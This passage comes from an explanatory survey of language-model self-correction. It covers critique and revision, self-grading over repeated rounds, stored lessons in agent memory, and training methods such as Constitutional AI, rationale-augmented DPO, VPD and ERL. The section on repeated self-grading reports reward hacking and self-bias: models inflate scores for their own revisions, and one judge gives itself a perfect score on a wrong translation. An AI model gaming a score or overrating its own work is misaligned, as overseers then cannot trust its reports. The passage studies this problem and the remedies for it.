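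Self-correction also worked with reliable outside information, or after training on large collections of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. Kamoi and colleagues add that a fair test must give the first attempt the same resources where possible. For example, a model that may search the web to check its answer should also be allowed to search before answering. The first attempt at a program can't use feedback from running the code, because the model hasn't written it yet.

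### Noticing, locating and repairing

To correct itself, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested these abilities separately. Models generally struggled to find mistakes, even clear-cut ones. Their performance improved on all five reasoning tasks when they were given the true location of the mistake.

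A critique that puts an error in the wrong place can make a model less likely to fix it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave models their own guesses about where they had gone wrong. With these hints, GPT-3.5 repaired 15% of its errors, down from 27%, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 13%, down from 29%. DeepSeek repaired eight of its 30 errors with hints and five without, which contradicts Li's conclusion that the hints hurt every model.

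Li also found that models that notice more of their errors do not always repair more of them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet they repaired about the same share. Haiku must have fixed many errors that it had not noticed in the first test, probably by solving the problem again. Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% for noticing errors. GPT-3.5's 82% may therefore reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong more than an ability to detect errors.

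Finding the error can be hard even with a reference. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports that models had trouble identifying the first wrong step in a student's work with the correct solution in view. <br>

Madaan and colleagues reviewed 35 failed revisions, and their results suggest that repair has two parts, choosing a fix and carrying it out. The critique gave the wrong location for the error in 33% of the failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model carried out a good suggestion incorrectly in only 6%.

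### When false alarms outweigh repairs

A critic also has to leave right answers alone. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong.

- The critic flags 60% of the wrong answers, which is 18. The model repairs half of these, gaining 9 right answers.
- The critic also flags 20% of the right answers, which is 14. The model spoils half of these, losing 7.
- The result is 70 + 9 − 7 = 72 right answers.

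If the critic instead flags 30% of the right answers, it raises 21 false alarms, and the model makes 10.5 of those answers wrong on average. That leaves 70 + 9 − 10.5 = 68.5 right answers, fewer than the 70 without revision. Revision breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 26%.

A more accurate model needs a critic that flags fewer right answers. If 90 of the 100 answers are right at the start, using the original critic fixes 3 answers and spoils 9, so the number of right answers falls to 84. The critic would have to flag fewer than 7% of the right answers to raise that number above 90.

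In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured this balance between correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones for 29 open-weight models. When most first answers are right, changing even a small share of them to wrong ones can cancel out many corrections, as with lessons kept in a prompt.

Revision lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 1.1 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It corrected 35% of the model's wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But 2,921 of the 3,270 first answers were right, so revision introduced 159 errors and corrected 122.

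Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. The largest gains should be read with caution. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, but it started at 17.4%, far below what the model normally scores on school mathematics. The initial prompt probably made its first answers worse, a problem Huang and colleagues also found in Self-Refine.

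One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer and 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. For another model on a test of causal reasoning, the classifier blocked revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56% to 84%. Training such a classifier requires questions with known answers.

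### The self-correction blind spot

Models sometimes miss errors in their own text but correct the same errors when someone else presents them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls this the self-correction blind spot. In one test, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model corrects the user. In the matching test, Tsui puts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, and the model ends the reply there without correcting the error.

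The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's accuracy when an error appears in its own reply instead of coming from the user. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error comes from the user and 20% when it appears in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

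Since the error is the same in both cases, the model must have the knowledge to fix it. Tsui traces the failure to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, at least half of the responses contained no words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two large sets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical response contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

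Adding the word "Wait" after the error worked even better, reducing the blind spot by 89% on average with no training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model. But every test item contained an error, so the tests could not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5%, and many were easy to spot. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. So the 64.5% also doesn't mean that models could catch most of their real mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer looks like its own. Tsui's figures suggest that this would catch some errors but miss most of them.

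### Reasoning models and newer tests

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests because they tend to question their own steps as they write. The early results are therefore a poor guide to current models, but a separate round of self-critique also has less left to fix.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback. Solving a SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of all questions.

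| Test and model | First answer | After revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| BBEH open questions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
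| HLE multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| HLE multiple choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

Self-critique succeeded most clearly on SAT, where the models corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no correct ones to wrong. Across the BBEH tasks, too, revision tended to help more where answers were easier to check.

On HLE, by contrast, Haiku's revisions turned 8.5 of its 11 percentage points of right answers (77%) into wrong ones. Both its original and revised answers were probably guesses. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's revisions made 27% of its right answers wrong, and its net gain was about one point. Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, so some of the gains might disappear if revision were compared with a majority vote using the same number of requests.

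*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people revised their answers under the same conditions. On multiple-choice mathematics, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both started at about 83% accuracy. After revision, people averaged 88.0% and Claude 81.5%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. When the task was to guess a film rating from a review, revision made all five models in the main test less accurate. Additional tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same general pattern.

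Tao and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that revision cannot bring a model closer to the right answer without outside information. The people in their experiment improved without it. The SAT results also show that a model can gain from information it already has, by doing a check it had skipped.

When Tao and colleagues told models which answers were wrong, some models recovered more right answers than random reshuffling would have, but others recovered fewer.

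Current models can therefore correct themselves on tasks where answers can be checked easily and decisively. On other reasoning tasks, the strongest models in these tests gained at most a point or two of accuracy, and sometimes lost some. Stronger models released since then may do better, but as first answers improve, there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to mistakenly flag as wrong.

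### Running code and training critics

Outside checks help mainly by showing which answers to leave alone. If a program passes a good set of tests, the model has no reason to rewrite it.

The tests have to be right, and a model that misunderstands a task may write a test that rejects a correct program. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a method that guides self-correction with signals from running code. The method gave misleading feedback on far fewer correct programs than two rival methods did. One of the rivals had the same model write and modify the tests, and its final programs were worse than the uncorrected ones.

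Where no program can check the answer, developers can train a separate critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) first compared untrained critics on writing tasks. A model judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions were hardly better. Giving the same critique to a larger writing model improved the revision much more than using a larger critic did. A weak model may be unable to act on a good critique, as with LEAP's lessons and TPO's advice.

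Kim and colleagues therefore trained a critic with eight billion parameters for one particular writing model. A model judge rewarded a critique if it identified a real weakness, the writing model followed it, and that aspect of the text improved. This critic's feedback led to better texts than feedback from a critic with 120 billion parameters that had not been trained this way. The evidence depends on model judges, which supplied both the training rewards and the final scores.

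*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo et al., 2026) trained one model to write scoring criteria for each answer and another to criticise and revise the answer under each criterion. GPT-5 judged that the revisions improved 73% of answers, left 20% unchanged and made 7% worse. These figures may overstate the gains in correctness, because GPT-5 also wrote the training examples, and it judged the results by the same criteria that had guided the revisions, which an answer can satisfy better without being more correct.

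## Repeated rounds in which a model grades its own work

When a model critiques its own work over repeated rounds, it uses each verdict to choose which draft to revise next or which lesson to store. One mistaken verdict can therefore affect everything that follows, whereas in a single round it spoils only one answer.

When a model grades its own revisions, the scores can rise even if the drafts don't improve. Suppose every draft of one of Ana's emails deserves 5 out of 10, and the model is equally likely to give each one a 4, 5 or 6. If a program always keeps the highest-scoring draft, its average score is 5.0 at the start, 5.67 after two revisions and 5.99 after ten. The average rises only because the program keeps drafts that the model overrated.

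Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If the model overrates pleasantries, every round adds more of them, and the score rises while the email gets further from what Ana would send. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

### Essays written for a model judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model judge 23 college application essays written by people and another copy revise them. In each round, the judge gave scores from 1 to 10 and advice, and the other copy revised the essay. After five rounds, hired readers with a background in the humanities scored every version by the same written criteria. Three readers scored each version, and no reader saw two versions from the same run.

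GPT-3.5 and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. After the revisions, GPT-3.5's scores were much higher than the readers', which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the readers' scores stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few revisions.

In one published run, on an essay about leading a school speaking team, the judge's scores were both inflated and noisy. In the second revision, the author reworded the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the judge raised the score for depth from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the score for detail from 9 to 7.

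GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the readers' scores rose in the later rounds. This suggests that stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish this.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores diverged from the readers' scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way. That doesn't fully explain why giving only one of them extra history would help, and the result needs to be replicated on more than 23 essays.

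Clearer evidence supports a simpler precaution, which is to have a separate copy of the model grade each essay on its own, with no history. GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the readers' when it graded this way.

### How self-bias grows

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, define a model's self-bias as the average amount by which it overrates its own outputs:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)$$

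Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the model's expected score for output $i$, $s_i$ is the true score and $n$ is the number of outputs. In their translation tests, a perfect translation scored 0, each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error subtracted 5, down to a minimum of −25. A bias of 10 is therefore like overlooking two major errors in every translation.

The model listed the errors in its Yoruba-to-English translation, revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the revision a higher score. A human rater checked samples of the translations from before and after ten rounds.

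| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The rater found no measurable improvement in quality. Part of the growth in bias must come from the rule for keeping revisions, since that rule favours overrated drafts even when the scoring errors are random.

In one example, the correct translation says that some mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 wrote the reverse, that healthy rats had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated". It then gave itself a perfect score of 0, while the human rater still gave it −11.

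The revisions made the translations more fluent, which may have misled the models. When the models paraphrased another system's translations in their own style, quality fell, but they judged the paraphrases better.

Translation quality did improve from round to round when the feedback came from outside the model. Xu and colleagues used a separate scoring model that had access to a correct translation. Its output gave the place, type and severity of each error but not the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice in two revisions, so it had been able to repair the error but had not detected it.

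Using a larger model also helped limit the bias. It kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 but levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Real improvements that a judge misses

Model judges can also underrate an answer that has improved. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tests this with two kinds of complaint. For the first kind, Gemini 3 Flash inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a program, and wrote a user's complaint explaining the fix. It used four types of error, which gave 2,000 cases. The second kind came from 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer for a reason that would matter to anyone asking the same question.

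Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revised every answer twice, once with the complaint in the prompt and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The figures are percentages, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Complaints and revising model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge preferred revision without feedback | Judge preferred revision with feedback |
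|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 | 37.8 | 27.2 |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 80.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 | 55.4 | 32.5 |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 | 51.8 | 35.0 |

(For Qwen3-8B on inserted errors, the paper's main text gives slightly lower resolution rates, 42.7% and 77.9%.)

If both revisions fixed the problem, a judge may have good reason to prefer the one made without feedback. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the revision with feedback fixed it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the fixed answer in 54.6% of these cases with inserted errors and in 34.0% with real complaints. Revisions without feedback contained relatively more style changes, which the judge seems to have rewarded.

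The exception is Qwen3-8B on inserted errors, where the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the fixed answer 80.8% of the time. Many of the errors that Qwen3-8B missed were probably easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro to spot. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, the figure fell to 67.6%. Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when judging Qwen3-8B's revisions. It was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the answer without help, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed the complaint. A model judge is therefore less reliable in the cases where outside feedback is most useful.

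The figures for real complaints are less certain, because the judge agreed less closely with human annotators about which ones were resolved. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for inserted errors and only 0.24 for real complaints. The researchers did not check the judge's preferences against human judgments, because annotators found the long answers too hard to compare.

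Still, the results are a reason for caution about any method that uses a model judge to select critiques or to prove that they work. A developer who looked only at win rates would conclude that real complaints made Gemini 3 Flash's revisions worse. A program that selected critiques by win rate could discard those that contained new information and keep those that led to more polish. Some of the win rates reported for Self-Refine and TPO may therefore be too high or too low. The writing-style experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because their judge had the author's own texts. A judge needs the information behind the critique, such as the user's complaint, a reference or a test result.

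### Wrong lessons in memory

A critique stored in a prompt or memory can affect every later task. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how their agent estimated distance with the haversine formula, which ignores roads, when a map website failed to load. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent stored this unreliable method as a lesson. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the formula in later tasks.

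ReasoningBank, a method that stores lessons from successes and failures, was tested on 812 web tasks with GPT-5-mini. In the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, the lessons raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. In shuffled orders, the success rate was on average 4.5 percentage points lower than with no memory. A program told the agent truthfully which tasks had succeeded, so errors in self-grading did not cause the drop. But the agent still had to work out why tasks had succeeded or failed, and some of its lessons recommended actions that were impossible in a web browser.

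The same method of storing lessons can help one model and harm another. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared a plain agent to one using ExpeL, which stores general rules drawn from past attempts. The table shows success rates in percent, without and with ExpeL.

| Model | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Online shopping (WebShop) | Science tasks (ScienceWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
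| Llama 4 Scout | 29.3 → 7.2 | 33.3 → 38.0 | 9.4 → 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4 → 88.0 | 36.0 → 47.3 | 27.2 → 32.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 96.7 | 43.3 → 38.6 | 44.2 → 51.3 |

Models sometimes draw wrong lessons from bad luck. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 current models the records of two tools, one that had worked at least 80% of the time and one that had worked at most 70%. In a scripted run, the better tool failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson about it. A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with the full records and either the lesson or an irrelevant note in its prompt. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% with the note. Six models showed a clear effect. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, any effect was below 10 percentage points.

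When the agent also grades itself, wrong answers enter the memory as successes. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models grade their own answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 accepted 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. A self-graded memory may still be better than none. On a test of writing database queries, an agent scored 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with a self-graded memory, and 56.9% when an additional check lowered the grades of suspicious entries.

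### Finding a mistake after training

Preference training is exposed to similar errors, because some developers let a model grade its own samples and then train it on those it ranks highest. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this selection before any training. Llama 2 7B had a bias of 8.75 on single translations, 14.1 on the translation it ranked highest of four, and 20.9 on the one it ranked highest of 32. Training on these top-ranked translations would teach the model to write the kind of text it overrates.

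Random mistakes probably do less harm in training than in a prompt. If 10% of preference labels are wrong at random, nine pairs in ten still push the weights in the right direction. But a single false lesson in the prompt, such as "Ana never uses greetings", is there for every email. A consistent bias, such as always favouring padding, doesn't average out with either method.

The methods differ most in how easily someone can fix a problem after noticing it. Ana can find the sentence about greetings in the prompt, delete it and test the next email. A developer can also read preference pairs, but there may be tens of thousands, and deleting one doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer has to train the model again or return to an earlier version, and returning to an earlier version also loses whatever the model has learned correctly since then.

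People can read a harmful lesson without recognising that it is harmful. The LEAP lessons that lowered Gemini Pro's accuracy, for example, looked correct to the researchers. Deleting a lesson may not remove its effects, because the lesson has already shaped the agent's actions and the agent may derive it again from the records of those actions. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, but their evidence for it is only correlational.

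In four comparisons, an agent that kept records of its attempts but wrote new guidance for each task and discarded it afterwards scored 3.3 to 28.0 points higher than a version that stored its guidance. The first agent's old mistakes could still return through the records it kept.

### Remedies and their evidence

Some of the strongest evidence supports giving the model fresh references. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, revisions that had been stagnant improved when the feedback was based on a correct translation. TICL also returns in every round to a text the user wrote, which limits how far its explanations can drift. Ana could supply new references with little effort, because every draft she rewrites before sending is another example of what she wanted.

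Using a different model as the judge does not always help much. Asadolahi and colleagues measured how well the grades in Claude Haiku 4.5's memory correlated with the truth, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The original self-grades scored 0.22. Corrections by GPT-5.4 raised this to 0.32, but a panel of three GPT-5.4 models reached only 0.27, partly because the two strongest made similar mistakes. A check that looked up outside evidence reached 0.81. In the user-feedback study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better than Gemini 3 Flash at judging Flash's revisions of the inserted errors (54.6% against 54.4%), though it was much better than Qwen3-8B at judging Qwen3-8B's revisions.

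Human spot checks can reveal a bias that all the model judges share. If a fifth of the lessons in a memory are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one wrong lesson about 89% of the time. The person checking still has to recognise the error, which is easier for Ana reading about her own style than for an annotator comparing two long programs.

People can also correct the judge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH* that a judge choosing between two answers can reach the right verdict through an unsound critique, and that training on verdicts alone reinforces such critiques. They used human critiques for 12,000 of 60,000 training pairs to teach a second model what a sound critique should cover. Judges trained using this second model did better on seven benchmarks than judges trained only on verdicts.

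A system can also test lessons before storing them. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) require each lesson to include the conditions in which it applies. A program tries the lesson on similar tasks, on cases chosen to expose overgeneralisation, and on tasks the agent could already do. The program then stores the lesson, rejects it, or narrows it once and retests it. Only 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful. In a preliminary study, broad lessons did more damage than specific ones, and narrowing them often removed the harm while keeping the benefit. The method needs tasks that a program can score, so Ana would have to judge the test emails herself.

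Better instructions for writing lessons help too. In Nakayashiki's experiment, telling the model to judge a decision by what was known at the time reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed the model to recommend no change reduced them to 3.1%. Ye and colleagues gave the model the grading criteria and the website's error messages, and told it which strategies to avoid. In one shuffled order, success rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% without memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes another safeguard, making the agent cite specific past episodes for each lesson. Requiring three recorded failures to support a claim that a service is unreliable, for example, would also guard against lessons from a single unlucky run.

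Harmful lessons that enter memory can be removed or given less weight later. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a memory that counts how often each lesson preceded a success or a failure, and gives less weight to those with bad records. The counts are a crude measure, since a good lesson may have a bad record because it comes up on hard tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that selectively adding and deleting entries improved performance by an average of 10 points over simpler policies.

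The easiest precaution is to limit the number of rounds. In Pan and colleagues' study, readers saw little improvement after the first revision on most criteria. When Xu and colleagues asked models to write texts containing about 30 given concepts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stopped improving after about five rounds. The right limit depends on the task, and a model's own score is a poor guide because it may keep rising after the output stops improving. It is safer to stop when an outside measure stops improving and return the version that did best on that measure.

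## Training on critiques: moving written feedback into the weights

The model has to process a lesson in Ana's prompt again for every email. A developer can instead use a critique only during training. The model uses the critique to improve an output, then learns through training to produce the better output when given only the task. Several methods combine written critiques with weight updates.

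### Training on revised outputs

Constitutional AI is an early example, developed at Anthropic to make a chatbot less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote a list of principles and used them as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful advice.
2. The same model critiques its answer according to a principle picked at random.
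3. The model rewrites the answer to address the critique. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give the final revision in response to the original prompt.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. In its critique, the model writes that doing this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then revises its answer to advise against it. The training example contains the request and the revised answer, but not the critique.

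Revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it rewrote its answer directly. In a second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to the principles, and these preference pairs supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. This stage improved the results considerably, so much of Constitutional AI's success comes from preference pairs as well as critiques. Crowdworkers preferred the final model to earlier ones trained on human labels of harmfulness.

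The critiques can also come from people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had a model use a human comment to write several refinements of an output. They selected the refinement that incorporated the most feedback and fine-tuned the model on it. For summarisation, this worked better than fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Learning from both comments and comparisons worked better than either alone.

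### Adding reasons to preference pairs

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add the missing reason to each preference pair. A language model reads each pair and writes a rationale for the preference. Training then uses the DPO loss with an extra term:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big) - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

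The first term is the ordinary DPO loss for the preferred text $y_w$ and the other text $y_l$. In the second term, $r$ is the rationale, and $\pi_\theta(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$ is the probability the model gives it when asked why $y_w$ is better. $\gamma$ sets how much the rationale counts. In Ana's case, training would make her email more likely relative to the padded draft, and the model more likely to explain that her email "asks directly and stops". Both tasks use the same weights, so learning to explain the preference can change how the model writes. After training, the model writes emails without any explanation.

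Just and colleagues report that DPO needed up to three times as many preference pairs without rationales as with them. With equal amounts of data, rationales improved the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model by 8–9%. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in pairs, because a rationale makes each pair longer.

The rationales also made the models less long-winded, and outputs became much shorter when the rationales included conciseness as a reason. This is some evidence that a stated reason can steer training away from accidental differences such as length. But the loss doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. If a rationale claims that Ana keeps emails short out of respect for her colleagues' time, training teaches the model that claim even if it is false.

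### Variational Policy Distillation

Another weakness of fine-tuning on revised outputs is that the model may be unable to produce such text by itself, and may learn to copy its surface features. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model on its own attempts. Its method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the task, while the teacher also sees feedback on the student's attempt.

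1. The student attempts each question eight times.
2. A program marks each attempt right or wrong. The teacher's prompt also receives written feedback, such as an error message, a successful attempt at the same question or a critique.
3. Training adjusts the teacher to give more probability to right attempts and less to wrong ones, relative to the student.
4. A program goes through the student's attempts token by token and compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

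Step 4 moves the feedback into the weights. It reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "Tom," and assigns 60% to "I", the start of a pleasantry, and 40% to "can't". The teacher, given the critique "Skip the pleasantry", assigns them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75. If the two agree at a later token, such as the time of the meeting, the divergence there is zero. The critique therefore affects training mainly at the words it concerns, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame.

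Step 3 cannot use ordinary DPO, which compares two texts written for the same prompt. Each attempt has its own feedback, so the teacher's prompts differ. VPD instead scores each attempt separately:

$$s = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the teacher's probability for attempt $y$ given task $x$ and feedback $c$, and the denominator is the student's probability without the feedback. Training pushes $s$ above a moving threshold for right attempts and below it for wrong ones. The current student serves as the reference model. This choice gave DITTO its worst result, but in VPD a fixed reference model did worse. Li and colleagues explain that using the current student keeps the teacher close enough for the student to follow.

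An earlier method, SDPO, leaves out step 3. Its teacher depends on the model's existing ability to use feedback, and it helps the student less as the student improves.

### Critiques from a single letter

Li and colleagues tested VPD on SciKnowEval, a collection of science questions. In one experiment, the model criticised its own failed attempts. Its prompt contained the question, the attempt and the letter of the correct option, but no worked solution. It had to explain in two or three sentences what misunderstanding caused the error, without simply stating the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent across biology, chemistry, materials science and physics.

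| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 47.9 |
| GRPO, scores only | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| SDPO, self-critiques | 67.5 | 74.9 |
| VPD, self-critiques | 72.0 | 78.1 |
| SDPO, successful attempts as feedback | 66.3 | 74.4 |
| VPD, successful attempts as feedback | 74.3 | 77.2 |

With self-critiques as feedback, VPD beat GRPO by 2.2 points on the smaller model and 5.0 on the larger one. SDPO beat GRPO on only one of the two models, so a critique was more useful when the teacher had also learned to use it.

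The paper calls these critiques autonomous, but the model is given the letter of the correct option, which makes the task much easier than judging an answer without a reference. The model can't mistake a wrong answer for a right one, but it can still invent a false reason for the error, and nobody checked the reasons. A critique may also reveal the correct option. We can't tell how much the explanation contributed without a comparison in which the teacher sees only the letter.

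VPD also improved programming performance, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B went from 28.1% to 49.6%, compared with 45.6% for GRPO and 47.3% for SDPO. But VPD's results depend on how often the teacher is updated. The main experiments updated it once for every five student updates. Updating it after every student update, or after every ten, cut the smaller model's average with successful attempts from 74.3% to about 70%, roughly GRPO's level.

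In mathematics, GRPO did better. SDPO's performance collapsed during training, and VPD only delayed the collapse. Li and colleagues suspect that imprecise feedback is especially harmful there because the student has to follow the teacher at every step. But the feedback in that experiment was a successful attempt by the same model, so the result doesn't show that written critiques fail in mathematics.

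VPD also scored lower than GRPO, 64.0% to 74.5%, on a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. If a model can't use a critique in its prompt, training the student to match the teacher also teaches it the teacher's errors. The other tests used Qwen with extended reasoning switched off, so they don't show whether VPD would help a model that already checks its own steps.

### Experiential Reinforcement Learning

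In VPD, the teacher never writes an improved answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, have the model try again and train it on the retries that work. Their method, ERL, works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task and receives a reward and a message about the outcome.
2. If the reward is below the maximum, the model writes a reflection on how to improve. Its prompt contains the attempt, the feedback and any stored reflection from an earlier success.
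3. The model attempts the task again with the new reflection in its prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the weights using both attempts and the reflection. The reflection receives the second attempt's reward.
5. If the second attempt earned any reward, supervised training teaches the model to produce it from the task alone.

Two of the tests were grid games. In FrozenLake, the model has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it has to push a box onto a target. The model saw a grid of letters and was not told what they meant or how the game worked. After moving onto a C in FrozenLake, for instance, it was told that it had fallen into a hole. It could then write "C is a hole, so go around it" and try again. If the second attempt succeeded, step 5 trained the model to avoid C from the start. The third test was HotpotQA with a search tool.

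The baseline was GRPO with outcome rewards only. It made ten attempts per task. ERL made four first attempts and up to four second attempts, and also wrote reflections, so the two methods used roughly equal computation. The table shows the average reward on new tasks, where 1 is the maximum.

| Model and task | Outcome rewards only | ERL | ERL without stored reflections | ERL without any reflection |
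|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
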